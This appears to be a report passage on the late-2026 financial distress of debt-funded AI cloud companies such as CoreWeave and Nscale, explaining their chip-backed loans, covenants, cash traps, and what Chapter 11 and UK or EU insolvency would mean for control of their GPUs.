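# What would follow if debt-funded AI cloud companies failed: chips, sites, access and control of computing power

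## What are neoclouds, and how close to default were they in late 2026?

A neocloud is a specialist cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, usually bought with borrowed money. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, which customers use to train or run AI models. The research firm Gartner (2026) uses the word slightly more broadly, for cloud providers built specifically for AI and other high-performance computing. The largest neocloud is CoreWeave, an American company listed on Nasdaq. Nebius is also publicly traded, and Lambda and the British company Nscale were preparing share sales in late 2026.

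Some of the leading AI developers depend on these companies for part of their computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData reported in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026).

In October 2026 investors turned against the debt that pays for the chips. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell to prices that usually signal a serious risk of default, and smaller companies struggled to raise money at all. As of 5 December 2026, no large neocloud is known to have defaulted.

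### What a neocloud sells, and why it borrows before it earns

The customer rents GPUs that the neocloud has already installed, networked and cooled. A startup may rent a few by the hour. The big contracts come from labs (companies that train AI models) and from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Jeffrey Moerdler, a data-centre lawyer at Haynes Boone, told the property news outlet Bisnow that many hyperscalers use neoclouds, their much smaller rivals, as a stopgap while they build their own capacity. He worried about what happens once they finish.

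Neoclouds seldom own the buildings they use. CoreWeave ran 49 data centres in March 2026 and leased essentially all of them (measuredai 2026, *Neoclouds*). A neocloud has to pay for chips and commit to leases and power before customers pay it any rent, so its costs run far ahead of its revenue while it is growing. CoreWeave expected capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion (Dina 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

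Lenders cover much of the difference because of the rental contracts. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for the capacity reserved whether or not it uses it. A lender can treat such a contract with Meta rather like a debt that Meta owes, provided the neocloud delivers working chips on time.

The borrowing usually happens one level below the company whose name is on the door. The neocloud sets up a special-purpose subsidiary, a separate company that owns one group of chips and the contracts attached to them, and that owes the debt on them. The debt is often a delayed-draw term loan (DDTL), which the subsidiary draws in stages as equipment goes in. CoreWeave numbers its own, from DDTL 1.0 in 2023 to DDTL 5.5 in August 2026. Some of these loans are non-recourse: apart from narrow exceptions, the lenders can claim only the subsidiary's assets and have no claim on the parent. With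 other loans the parent adds a guarantee. In simplified form, the money moves like this:

> Customer → rental fees → subsidiary that owns the chips → interest and repayments → chip lenders
>
> Whatever remains → parent company → interest → unsecured bondholders → anything left → shareholders

The bondholders on the second line have no chips as collateral. They depend on the money the subsidiaries send to the parent company after paying the chip lenders.

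CoreWeave's interest rates follow this order fairly closely. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), takes each loan's effective rate from the company's latest quarterly report. DDTL 4.0, the non-recourse loan that relies only on Meta's contract, cost 7%. Loans with CoreWeave's own guarantee were no cheaper. Most cost 9% to 11%, and the first, from July 2023, cost 15%.

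The limit on how much those loans advance matters more for the events of October. DDTL 5.5 advances only 70% of the cost of the GPUs. The neocloud has to cover the other 30% with unsecured bonds, new shares, customers' prepayments or spare cash from older contracts. If it can't, it can't build, even when lenders are willing to finance its chips.

### Falling shares, distress, default and liquidation

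News coverage of neoclouds often runs together four conditions that have quite different consequences.

A falling share price means that investors expect the owners to receive less. It takes no cash out of the company, but it makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive. Debt is distressed when bonds or loans trade as if default were likely, even though the company may be paying everyone on time. A common rule of thumb among traders is that debt is distressed when its yield is at least ten percentage points above that of government bonds. Default is a breach of the loan's terms, such as a missed payment, that gives lenders the right to act. Liquidation is the end of the company, with its assets sold to pay creditors.

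A company can stop at any of these points. Many distressed borrowers recover, and many that default keep operating under Chapter 11, the US court procedure for reorganising a business's debts or selling it while it runs. On 23 November, advisers interviewed for Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (2026) still treated a neocloud failure as hypothetical, and they expected that one would lead to a restructuring or a change of owner.

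### The October sell-off

Investor opinion had already shifted once that year. In June, the data-centre developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade) at 7% to fund a building for CoreWeave. A similar sale the previous November had cost 10% (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

The reversal began on 7 October, when worries about the economy and AI spending set off a worldwide fall in AI-related securities. The Australian neocloud Firmus Technologies had started marketing a share sale that week but shelved it within three days, citing a lack of investor appetite (Burns, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, 2026). CoreWeave's shares lost more than 25% in the five trading days to 16 October, according to Reuters figures repeated by EconoTimes (*CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16%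 as Earnings Week Begins*, 2026). Bonds that the company had sold in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by then (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). Junk bonds in general had weakened too, but only to an average yield of 8.41% (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026), so most of the damage was specific to CoreWeave and companies like it.

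Neoclouds suffered two more setbacks the following week. Microsoft cancelled a UK data-centre project with Nscale, which put Nscale's planned share sale in doubt, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. On 20 October Elice Group, often described as South Korea's CoreWeave, began trading on the KOSDAQ. Its shares fell by over 32% on the first day, although investors had applied for almost 400 times the number on offer. Elice had set the price on 6 October, the day before the rout. One portfolio manager told Burns that a few weeks earlier nobody would have cared about small overseas events like these.

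The price of CoreWeave's debt fell again. The table gives prices from Burns per $100 of face value. The loans pay a margin over SOFR, the benchmark US overnight interest rate.

| CoreWeave debt | What stands behind it | Price in the week of 19 October | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.75bn of 9.75% notes due 2031 | The parent's promise only | Low of 79.25 (yield about 16%) | Had been above 83 on 19 October |
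| $1.25bn of 9.625% six-year notes | The parent's promise only | Low of 77.5 (yield 15.7%) | Down 3.25 |
| $2.6bn loan due September 2031, SOFR + 5.5% | Chips, contracts and a parent guarantee | 97.75 to 98.75 | Down about 3 since 1 October |
| $3.1bn loan due November 2031, SOFR + 4.5% | Chips and contracts | 99 to 99.5 | Fell below 100 the week before |
| $8.5bn loan due March 2032 (DDTL 4.0) | Chips serving Meta, and Meta's contract | 98.5 to 99.5 | Down about 1 |

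### Where investors expected the losses

If the issuer didn't default, a buyer of the 9.75% notes at 79.25 would collect $9.75 a year and $100 in 2031, a return of about 16% a year. Government bonds yielded about 3.9% in March, judging from the terms of DDTL 4.0. If they were still near that level, the notes yielded about 12 percentage points more, which is past the usual threshold for distressed debt.

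That gap gives a rough estimate of the yearly chance of default, because it should about equal that chance multiplied by the share of their money that creditors would lose. On the conventional assumption that unsecured creditors get back 40 cents on the dollar, they would lose 60%, so a gap of 12 percentage points implies a 20% chance of default each year. Bondholders took default seriously at these prices, but they probably thought the chance was a good deal lower than 20%, because part of the gap compensates them for holding debt that is volatile and hard to sell.

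The prices of the chip-secured loans hardly moved by comparison. This is partly because the $2.6 billion loan repays in monthly instalments, so lenders get their money back sooner on average and a rise in the yield they demand lowers the price less. But the repayment schedule explains only some of the difference. The yield on the notes had risen by more than six percentage points since June. The same rise on the loan would have cut its price by roughly 13 points, but the price fell by only about three.

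The prices suggest that investors expected any losses to fall mainly on the parent's unsecured creditors and shareholders, because customers would keep paying for the chips and those payments would go to the chip lenders first. The prices are much weaker evidence of what the chips would sell for at auction, since a lender relying on Meta's contract may never have to sell them.

### From November to early December

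CoreWeave reported its third-quarter results on 10 November. According to Dina, revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, while the net loss grew from $110 million to $709 million. Interest cost $846 million, about four times the operating income of $207 million. That ratio makes the company's immediate cash position look worse than it is, because operating income is calculated after deducting depreciation, which is not a cash payment. But the loans must be repaid in cash, and Cape Fear Advisors point out that the guaranteed loans fall due over about four and a half years, while CoreWeave depreciates its equipment over six. Total debt was about $46.9 billion at the end of September, up from $35.6 billion in June.

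The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that CoreWeave did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 at the yields then on offer. The company was raising money from other sources. It had sold about $4.2 billion of convertible notes (bonds that holders can exchange for shares) during the quarter, expected about $9 billion in customers' prepayments and deposits within three months, and set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. It was also planning another loan tied to customer contracts, with an investment-grade rating and a yield of 7% to 7.5%. That was about half the yield on its junk bonds, which implies that the bonds yielded roughly 14% to 15% in mid-November. They had recovered only slightly from October's lows. At the end of the month Scott (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Surges 18%*, still contrasted cheerful shareholders with a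 wary bond market.

In early December, CoreWeave therefore had distressed bonds but no reported default, and it could still get secured loans. Nscale's problem was different. It had filed for a US share sale on 18 September (Nscale, 2026). In an amended filing in November, it reported $5.5 billion of debt and stated that it would need more capital (Dina, 2026, *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). It had lost $1.02 billion in six months. Its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic were worth $103.4 billion, but it had no committed financing for the $44.6 billion Anthropic project (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*).

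Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) said on 10 November that Nscale might delay its listing, though Reuters could not confirm this. By 4 December, *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, was relaying reports that the listing had moved to early 2027, most likely March. It also said that Nscale had to raise $30 billion or more for its data centres and could lose its Anthropic contract if funding or construction fell short. A company in that position could fail before it became a large neocloud, so its failure would not necessarily appear as a large neocloud's default.

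Lambda was also still preparing its sale in early December. In Indonesia, banks had agreed in September to provide a $3.1 billion loan for the company ZanKore and planned to pass parts of it on to other lenders. They missed their October target, and Cape Fear Advisors still listed the loan as waiting on 5 December, with the terms of Nvidia's support unfinished.

Very few neocloud failures are on record. Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud* describes a Munich company with 24 employees and $6.6 million of funding that is reportedly in liquidation. The evidence is a Reddit post and the letters "i.L." after the company's name on its website, which mark a German company that is winding up. Owners can choose to wind up a solvent company, so Genesis Cloud may not be insolvent. It had cut its hourly price for an older gaming GPU, the RTX 3090, from $1.70 to $0.70 between early 2022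 and March 2023, and a small firm renting out such cards could well have stopped making a profit. We can infer little from its case about a borrower with $46.9 billion of debt and Meta as a customer.

### The warnings and the replies

The most quoted warning came from Elon Musk on 25 October. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) reports that he was replying on social media to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had written about disorganised neoclouds and stranded compute in 2027. Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation". Both men had an interest in the outcome. Musk's SpaceX was itself raising tens of billions of dollars for GPUs, and Palihapitiya owns land with a working power supply, which would gain value if such sites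 became the scarce asset. Musk also overstated how far debt markets had closed, since CoreWeave, which has little revenue from outside AI data centres, was discussing a loan at 7% to 7.5% two weeks later. His description seems closer to the truth for companies without a customer like Meta.

On 26 October the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch, in *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026), reported Gartner's prediction that more than 80% of neoclouds would struggle to stay independent. The forecast is milder than it sounds, because losing independence includes being bought, perhaps at a good price. In its June announcement Gartner had also predicted that neoclouds would take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion a year, which is four times what CoreWeave expected to earn in 2026. Both forecasts could come true if a few large neoclouds survive.

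Goldman Sachs upgraded CoreWeave's shares on 19 October, arguing that investors were overestimating the company's future borrowing costs and underestimating the returns on its chips. CoreWeave's bonds rose for a day. November's loan talks gave some support to the argument about borrowing costs, at least for debt with a strong customer behind it. George Schultze, who runs a fund that invests in distressed companies, told Burns that CoreWeave was a prime example of an overleveraged balance sheet and would need new equity. He and Goldman may both be right, since a company can own profitable chips and still owe too much.

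Defenders also point to contracted revenue. CoreWeave's backlog grew from $99.4 billion in March to $132.5 billion in September, about ten times its expected 2026 revenue. This partly answers Moerdler's complaint, also made to Bisnow, that neoclouds sign 15-year leases while their customers commit for three years at most. That mismatch looks more dangerous for small companies that rent by the hour. But neoclouds still have to build the capacity to fulfill their backlogs, mostly with borrowed money. Martina Raveni, an analyst at GlobalData, warned that they may not deliver if lenders pull back, and Nscale's Anthropic contract is the obvious example.

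The strongest reply is that the chips themselves are in demand. In August CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that rents for the newest Nvidia chips were setting records and that older ones were fetching prices last seen years before, according to Fortune (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but Greg Clark of the IT company GDT, who advises customers, also told Kulp in November that spare capacity was very hard to find. Feeley cites an index in which short-term rents for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. The two accounts cover different periods, and together they suggest that rents can change a lot within the life of a single loan. High rents in 2026 made it more likely that someone would want the chips if their owner failed, but they did not provide the 30% of each new purchase that chip lenders leave the parent company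 to fund. Nscale and Lambda depended heavily for that money on share sales they had yet to complete.

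## What happens, step by step, when a neocloud cannot pay its lenders?

A neocloud in trouble would probably break a condition of its loans months before it missed a payment. Its lenders could then waive the breach, ask the owners for new money, hold back cash or demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. How far the damage spread would depend on which company in the group owed the debt, because only some chip lenders can pursue the parent company.

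CoreWeave is a good example because it has filed its main loan agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The later steps are untested because no large neocloud is known to have defaulted.

### From late chips to a broken loan condition

The trouble would most likely start when chips earn no rent. If a building or its power supply is late, the subsidiary that borrowed for the chips owes interest before its customer owes anything. A finished site can lose revenue too. *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that customers may have the right not to pay if service falls below the agreed level. Smaller penalties also add up, so a take-or-pay contract can bring in considerably less than its headline value.

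Customers may also leave when their contracts end. DDTL 5.5, the $2.6 billion loan of August 2026, lets CoreWeave renew the original contracts or rent the capacity to someone else, within limits that the lenders set. Those lenders are therefore taking some risk that rents will be lower by then.

Lenders try to catch such problems early with a debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a borrower has left after running costs divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. For DDTL 4.0, the $8.5 billion loan behind Meta's capacity, CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives the minimum as 1.15. Suppose the subsidiary owes its lenders $100 million over some period and has $110 million available. It can pay them in full, but its ratio is 1.10, so it has broken the terms of the loan. The minimum for DDTL 5.5 is 1.35, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan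 at Wider Spread* (2026). Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0, available cash means money that customers have actually paid, plus receipts from interest-rate hedges.

For DDTL 4.0, the ratio doesn't apply until the subsidiary has finished drawing the loan or until July 2027, whichever comes first. A default before then would more likely come from a missed payment or from serious trouble with the customer contract, which is itself an event of default.

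A fall in chip prices is a less direct threat. The ratio in DDTL 4.0 compares cash with debt payments, so the subsidiary could pass that test even if resale prices collapsed, as long as Meta kept paying. Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy* describes lenders demanding extra collateral when GPU prices drop, and some neocloud lenders may well have that right.

### Waivers and new money

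CoreWeave's lenders have already changed a loan's terms to accommodate late deliveries. On 31 December 2025 they amended DDTL 3.0, a loan that pays for chips serving OpenAI. CoreWeave guarantees the loan and was a party to the *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026). The stated purpose was to match the loan to the delivery dates CoreWeave had described on its third-quarter earnings call.

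An investment newsletter, *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* (2026), sets out the new terms. Its author recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured bonds and shares, so the extracts from the filings are more useful than the conclusions. The lenders agreed to:

- lower the minimum cash balance to $100 million for March and April 2026
- postpone the first test of the coverage ratio to 31 October 2027, 22 months after the amendment
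- postpone a separate test, called the contract realization ratio, to 28 February 2026
- accept any number of "equity cures" until 28 October 2026, and a limited number after that

An equity cure is new money that the owner puts into the subsidiary to make up for a failed test.

The newsletter treats the amendment as a sign of operating stress, but notes that healthy construction lending often involves such adjustments. Both descriptions fit, because CoreWeave was late but the lenders had little reason to punish it. The subsidiary had drawn only $340 million by the end of 2025, and the parent had guaranteed all of it. Lenders had already made a concession on another loan, DDTL 2.0. CoreWeave's *Third Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2026), which changed that loan in February 2025, refers to a waiver they had granted on 31 December 2024.

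It is harder to predict how patient lenders would be with DDTL 4.0, which is far larger and has no full guarantee. According to the newsletter, they would probably be less cooperative because the subsidiary's cash is all they can collect. But that limit could just as easily make them careful, since their best hope of repayment is a working fleet that Meta is paying for. They therefore have good reason to keep the cash and leave the chips where they are.

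Waivers also work only while somebody is willing to put in more money. The newsletter describes an "equity cure obligation" that would drain the parent company, but under a non-recourse loan the owner can normally choose whether to add money to cure a breach. CoreWeave could refuse to rescue a subsidiary it expected to lose anyway. If it wanted to rescue one but could sell neither bonds nor shares, the right to cure would be of little use.

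### How cash stops reaching the parent

A subsidiary's problems can cut off its parent's income even without a default. CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0 was the first loan secured by AI hardware and a customer contract to earn an investment-grade rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that acted for its lead banks. Two reasons for the rating are the lenders' control over the cash and the Meta contracts behind the loan, which Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) put at $19 billion or more.

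The subsidiary must use its revenue to pay running costs first, then interest and principal, and then to fill its reserve accounts. It can pass what remains to CoreWeave only if the projected coverage ratio is at least 1.20.

A cash trap also holds back all the surplus if there is a material breach of the customer contract that gives the customer or the subsidiary the right to end it, or if CoreWeave itself goes bankrupt. Either can happen without Meta cancelling anything. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* quotes both triggers from section 2.20 of the loan agreement.

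The subsidiary in the earlier example owes $100 million. Leaving aside its reserve accounts, if it has $130 million available, it pays its lenders and can send $30 million to CoreWeave. If it has $117 million, it still pays its lenders on time, but CoreWeave gets nothing. If it has less than $115 million, it has breached the loan agreement. A cash trap would also block the $30 million payment in the first case.

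The subsidiary's surplus cash is large enough to matter to CoreWeave's bondholders. If the subsidiary draws all $8.5 billion and repays it evenly between mid-2027 and March 2032, it will owe roughly $2 billion a year in principal and interest. If its cash flow is 1.20 times those payments, the ratio the rating agency DBRS used for the operating phase, the surplus would be about $400 million a year. CoreWeave has sold four issues of ordinary unsecured bonds, which carry about $730 million a year in interest if all are still outstanding. If the surplus didn't reach CoreWeave, the company would lose cash that could cover more than half of that interest.

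Outsiders can't easily judge how likely a material breach is, because the definition depends partly on service levels that CoreWeave redacted from the public version of the contract. DBRS considered the required availability "highly achievable" and thought the subsidiary could absorb further downtime and still cover its debt payments. But if its cash only equaled those payments (a coverage ratio of 1.0), the lenders would be paid and nothing would be left for the parent. This fits the wide gap in October between the prices of the Meta-backed loan and the unsecured bonds.

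### When lenders call in the loan

If nobody cures the breach and the lenders won't waive it, they can accelerate the loan, which makes the whole balance payable at once. The lenders usually have to give notice, but acceleration can be automatic when the borrower files for bankruptcy. Acceleration may also add to the debt. Under the DDTL 5.0 agreement, the borrower owes a premium if the loan is accelerated within three years of signing. Until May 2027 the premium is a "make-whole" amount, which compensates lenders for interest they will no longer earn. It then drops to 2% for a year and 1% for the next. On a fully drawn loan of $3.1 billion, 2% is $62 million. A bankruptcy court might not allow the lenders' claim to the premium.

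CoreWeave guarantees DDTL 5.0 unconditionally, as it disclosed when it signed the loan in May (CoreWeave, 2026). It has given such guarantees since its first big chip-backed loan, which was covered by the *Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (CoreWeave, 2023). The lenders can therefore take the subsidiary's chips and pursue CoreWeave for any remaining debt. If they are owed $3 billion and recover $2 billion from the chips, they can claim the other $1 billion from CoreWeave. Unsecured bondholders then get a smaller share of whatever the parent has left, because they must share it with the lenders.

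CoreWeave could not simply pay off a demand of that size. The Energy Mag reported that it had $2.24 billion of unrestricted cash and $25.15 billion of debt at the end of March. Its debt has grown a great deal since. If lenders accelerated a large guaranteed loan, they would probably force the parent into a restructuring, so threatening to accelerate is often more useful to them than doing it.

DDTL 4.0 is non-recourse, with narrow exceptions. CoreWeave's guarantee covers only "bad acts", such as fraud, wilful damage, misuse of the collateral and a voluntary bankruptcy filing. It does not cover late installation or poor service.

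The loan's terms also protect the subsidiary from its parent's financial troubles. The 8-K mentions "cross-defaults", in which a default on one debt counts as a default on another. According to the newsletter's reading of the clause, it covers debts above $100 million owed by the subsidiary or its immediate holding company, and it generally applies only once other lenders have demanded early repayment or have not been repaid at maturity. It does not cover CoreWeave's own debts. CoreWeave could therefore default on its bonds while the Meta subsidiary kept paying its lenders, at least for a time.

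### What Chapter 11 changes

Most companies try a private restructuring before going to court. Lenders might extend the loans, and bondholders might swap their bonds for shares. But bond terms usually require each holder's consent to a cut in what that holder is owed, so a few can refuse and hope the others accept cuts. A Chapter 11 plan can bind the holders who refuse. A class of creditors accepts the plan if those voting for it hold at least two-thirds of the debt voted and make up more than half of the voters.

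Filing also immediately triggers the automatic stay, which bars creditors from seizing the bankrupt company's property or pressing it for old debts without the court's permission. The stay applies to secured lenders too, so even a lender with a valid claim on 50,000 GPUs can't repossess them without that permission. But it protects only companies that have filed. If CoreWeave filed and the Meta subsidiary did not, the stay would cover CoreWeave's shares in its holding companies but would not normally cover the subsidiary's chips.

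The company then chooses which contracts to keep. To keep one, it must make up for any past defaults and show that it can perform in future. If it rejects a contract, the other side gets a claim for damages, which is usually unsecured and may bring in only a few cents on the dollar. A neocloud would want to keep a profitable contract with Meta and reject the lease on a half-built site that it could no longer afford to fill. It could also reject contracts with customers, even those who had paid in advance. Customers generally can't cancel just because the neocloud has filed for bankruptcy, but they may be able to leave if the service stops.

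All this takes cash, because power companies and engineers expect prompt payment. Customers' rent is usually part of the chip lenders' collateral, so the company can't spend it unless the lenders agree or the court finds that they have adequate protection. The company will therefore often need a new loan, known as debtor-in-possession financing. The court can rank this loan ahead of older unsecured debts, and also ahead of existing secured debts if those lenders have adequate protection. Existing lenders often provide the loan themselves, which keeps an outsider from ranking ahead of them and lets them set conditions, such as a deadline for selling the business.

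With the court's approval, the company can sell chips, contracts or a whole site free of old debts before a full plan is in place. Compute Law Blog puts the time needed at as little as 30 to 90 days. Secured lenders can normally bid with the debt they are owed instead of cash. If they are owed $2 billion, they can bid up to $2 billion without finding new money, and a rival would have to pay more than that in cash to beat a full bid. The price that chips would fetch is uncertain, but if other bids are too low, lenders can use this credit bid to take the chips themselves. If they win, they will own the GPUs and need somebody to run them.

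If there is no viable business to reorganise, the court can convert the case to Chapter 7. A trustee then takes over from the managers and sells what is left.

### Orb Energy and the question of ownership

The stay covers property in which the bankrupt company has an interest, so ownership of the hardware can decide the outcome. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on this point for computing hardware in *In re Orb Energy Co* (2025), although the hardware was bitcoin-mining machines.

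Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines, placed servers and their cooling containers in Orb's Texas data centre in late 2024. Orb was supposed to house them for a fee while they mined bitcoin for Bitmain. But Bitmain never paid a $740,275 deposit, and Orb sent the bitcoin to its own wallet. On 3 April 2025, Bitmain gave notice that it was withdrawing its equipment. Orb opposed the withdrawal in a state court, which let it keep running the machines and selling bitcoin to cover its expenses.

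Orb filed for Chapter 11 on 5 August and asked the next day to keep the hosting contract. After a three-day hearing, Judge Alfredo Pérez ruled against it on 15 December because Bitmain's April notice had ended the contract before the bankruptcy, even though the notice never used the word "terminate". The bankruptcy stay didn't protect the machines either, because Bitmain still owned them and Orb had waived any right to hold them as security for unpaid bills. Orb might still be able to sue over the deposit, but that gave it no right to the machines.

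The ruling would help an equipment owner more than a lender. A neocloud's subsidiary typically owns its GPUs, and its lenders have a security interest, which is a right to take the GPUs if the debt goes unpaid. If the subsidiary files for bankruptcy, the chips become part of its estate and the stay applies. Bitmain's position is closer to that of a company that leases GPUs to a neocloud, or a customer that houses its own chips there. Even a lease may not protect the owner, because US courts usually treat it as a disguised loan if the user can buy the equipment for a token sum at the end.

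The reverse case, in which the landlord fails, fits neoclouds better. CoreWeave puts its own chips in other companies' buildings, so it would then be in Bitmain's position. *Orb* suggests that it should have clear title and a written waiver of the landlord's claims, and that it should expect delay. Bitmain had both protections and still waited more than eight months after its notice for a favourable ruling. The decision of one bankruptcy judge applying Texas contract law doesn't bind other courts, though the reasoning about the stay is fairly conventional.

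### Why a non-recourse subsidiary still needs its parent

The legal separation around DDTL 4.0 protects the lenders' money better than it protects the service. Special-purpose subsidiaries seldom have their own employees. The parent's engineers replace failed parts, and its software divides the work among thousands of chips. If those engineers left during a bankruptcy, the subsidiary could fail to deliver what Meta is paying for. Meta might then withhold payment or end the contract, and the parent's bankruptcy would have caused the subsidiary to default despite the legal separation.

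The lenders have some ways to prevent this. Running costs are paid first, so the subsidiary can keep paying for staff and power while the cash trap is closed. If CoreWeave were in Chapter 11, it would also want to preserve a business worth selling. But it could ask the court to let it reject an unprofitable agreement to operate the chips, which would leave the subsidiary with a claim for damages and nobody to run the chips.

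The subsidiary is also tied to CoreWeave through the buildings it uses at Applied Digital's campus in Ellendale, North Dakota. In March 2026 CoreWeave transferred its lease on one 150-megawatt building to the subsidiary. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) explains that CoreWeave also gave up two of the four data halls in a 100-megawatt building next door, which the subsidiary then leased. CoreWeave still rents the other two. If the subsidiary's lease on its two halls ends early, they go back under CoreWeave's lease, and the chip lenders could then have a claim on machines in a hall that someone else controls.

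CoreWeave also promised to pay the subsidiary's rent in certain circumstances. Under Applied Digital's *Unconditional Springing Guaranty of Payment and Performance* (2026), this promise takes effect if the subsidiary loses its customer agreement for the space, if it misses payments on the chip loan or if either company goes bankrupt. If the subsidiary rejects the larger building's lease in bankruptcy, CoreWeave must take over the lease at the landlord's request. The promise is worth least if CoreWeave's own bankruptcy is what activates it. The promise gives the landlord recourse to CoreWeave, which the chip lenders lack because DDTL 4.0 is non-recourse.

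Lenders to power stations and toll roads also depend on one operator. They commonly sign a direct agreement with the customer, who promises to warn them before ending the contract, allow extra time to fix the problem and accept a qualified replacement operator. CoreWeave's public summary of DDTL 4.0 lists the lenders' collateral and the events of default, but it doesn't name a replacement operator or describe how the lenders would appoint one. The DDTL 5.0 agreement provides for operating reports and a technical adviser, whose name CoreWeave redacted. The reports and adviser would help lenders notice that an operator was failing, but wouldn't necessarily help them find a replacement.

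Even a well-drafted right to replace the operator might be hard to use. The new company would need engineers who could run a cluster of this size, and possibly a licence for CoreWeave's software or time to install its own. It would also have to satisfy Meta. Clifford Chance notes that most contracts in this market are too new for a standard to have developed. Lenders may prefer to pay the bankrupt parent to keep operating the chips. That would give the parent some bargaining power over them, although they have no claim on it and owe it nothing.

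The parent could also try to take the subsidiary into Chapter 11 with it. The guaranty requires the subsidiary to have an independent manager, whose usual job is to refuse a bankruptcy filing that would serve only the parent. A voluntary filing would also expose CoreWeave to a claim under its "bad acts" guarantee. Both discourage such a filing, but it has a well-known precedent. When the shopping-mall owner General Growth Properties filed in 2009, it replaced independent managers and took many solvent property subsidiaries into bankruptcy. A New York court refused to dismiss their cases and let surplus rent continue to flow to the parent, with some protection for the subsidiaries' lenders. A judge could take the same view of an AI cloud company whose parts depend on one another to work.

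Merging the companies' assets and debts into one pool would be a more drastic step. Compute Law Blog describes this as a rare last resort for companies that ignored their separateness so thoroughly that creditors treated them as one, or whose affairs have become too entangled to separate. CoreWeave's separate accounts and leases would make either condition difficult to show. No court has yet ruled on an AI data-centre subsidiary of this kind.

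### Companies and chips in Britain or the EU

Nscale is British, and some American neoclouds have hardware in Europe. The same amendment to DDTL 2.0 names CoreWeave companies in Britain, Spain and Sweden, and servers in Sweden. Under US law, a bankrupt company's estate includes its property "wherever located and by whomever held", a phrase the *Orb* ruling quotes. In practice, a creditor with no business in the United States might ignore an American court until a local court supported it.

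Administration is Britain's nearest equivalent to Chapter 11 for a company that has run out of money. It also stops creditors from seizing assets, but an outside insolvency practitioner, the administrator, runs the company instead of its directors. A lender with security over substantially the whole business can usually appoint the administrator without a court hearing. Administrators have no general power to put a new loan ahead of a lender's fixed claim on the chips, so rescue money may depend more on existing lenders' consent than it does in Chapter 11. A separate procedure, the restructuring plan, lets a court impose new terms on creditors who vote against them.

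Customers may also find it easier to leave a British neocloud than an American one. British law stops many suppliers from cancelling a contract just because the company they supply has become insolvent, but it does not similarly restrict the company's customers. If a British neocloud's contract let the customer leave on insolvency, the neocloud might lose that contract, its most valuable asset, just when it needed a buyer. An American company in Chapter 11 could usually keep the contract.

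The EU has no single bankruptcy procedure. EU rules require every member state to offer a way to restructure before insolvency, which can stop creditors from enforcing their claims for up to 12 months in total, but national law governs much of the rest. A lender's rights over chips in one member state generally survive when a main insolvency case opens in another, so the location of the servers can matter as much as the nationality of their owner. Clifford Chance adds that differences in security law make it hard to pool assets from several European countries as collateral. Lenders to a company with sites in three countries might have to enforce their claims in three legal systems.

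### Four default paths

The table follows US rules and assumes a corporate group structured like CoreWeave's. Shareholders lose first in every case, so the last column also lists the creditors who lose next.

| Path | Do the chips keep running? | Who controls them? | Who bears the first loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders waive a breach or agree a private restructuring | Yes, almost certainly | The neocloud's managers, under tighter conditions from lenders | Shareholders, as new shares dilute them; then unsecured bondholders, if they accept less than they are owed |
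| The parent enters Chapter 11 and a non-recourse subsidiary stays out | Probably, if the parent's staff and software remain available and the customer keeps paying | The subsidiary legally, with the parent operating the chips and the lenders holding back surplus cash | Shareholders, then the parent's unsecured creditors |
| The parent and its guaranteed subsidiaries enter Chapter 11 and sell the business | Mostly, if somebody finances the case; unprofitable sites may close | The company under court supervision, then the buyer or the lenders who bid their debt | Shareholders, then unsecured creditors; chip lenders lose if the sale and their claim on the parent don't cover the loan |
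| A subsidiary loses its customer and the lenders seize or liquidate its chips | Many stop until a new customer and operator are in place | The lenders or a trustee, then whoever buys the chips | The parent, which loses the money it put into the subsidiary; then the chip lenders if the loan is non-recourse, or the parent's other creditors as well if it is guaranteed |

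## How would a forced sale of AI chips work, and how much would lenders recover?

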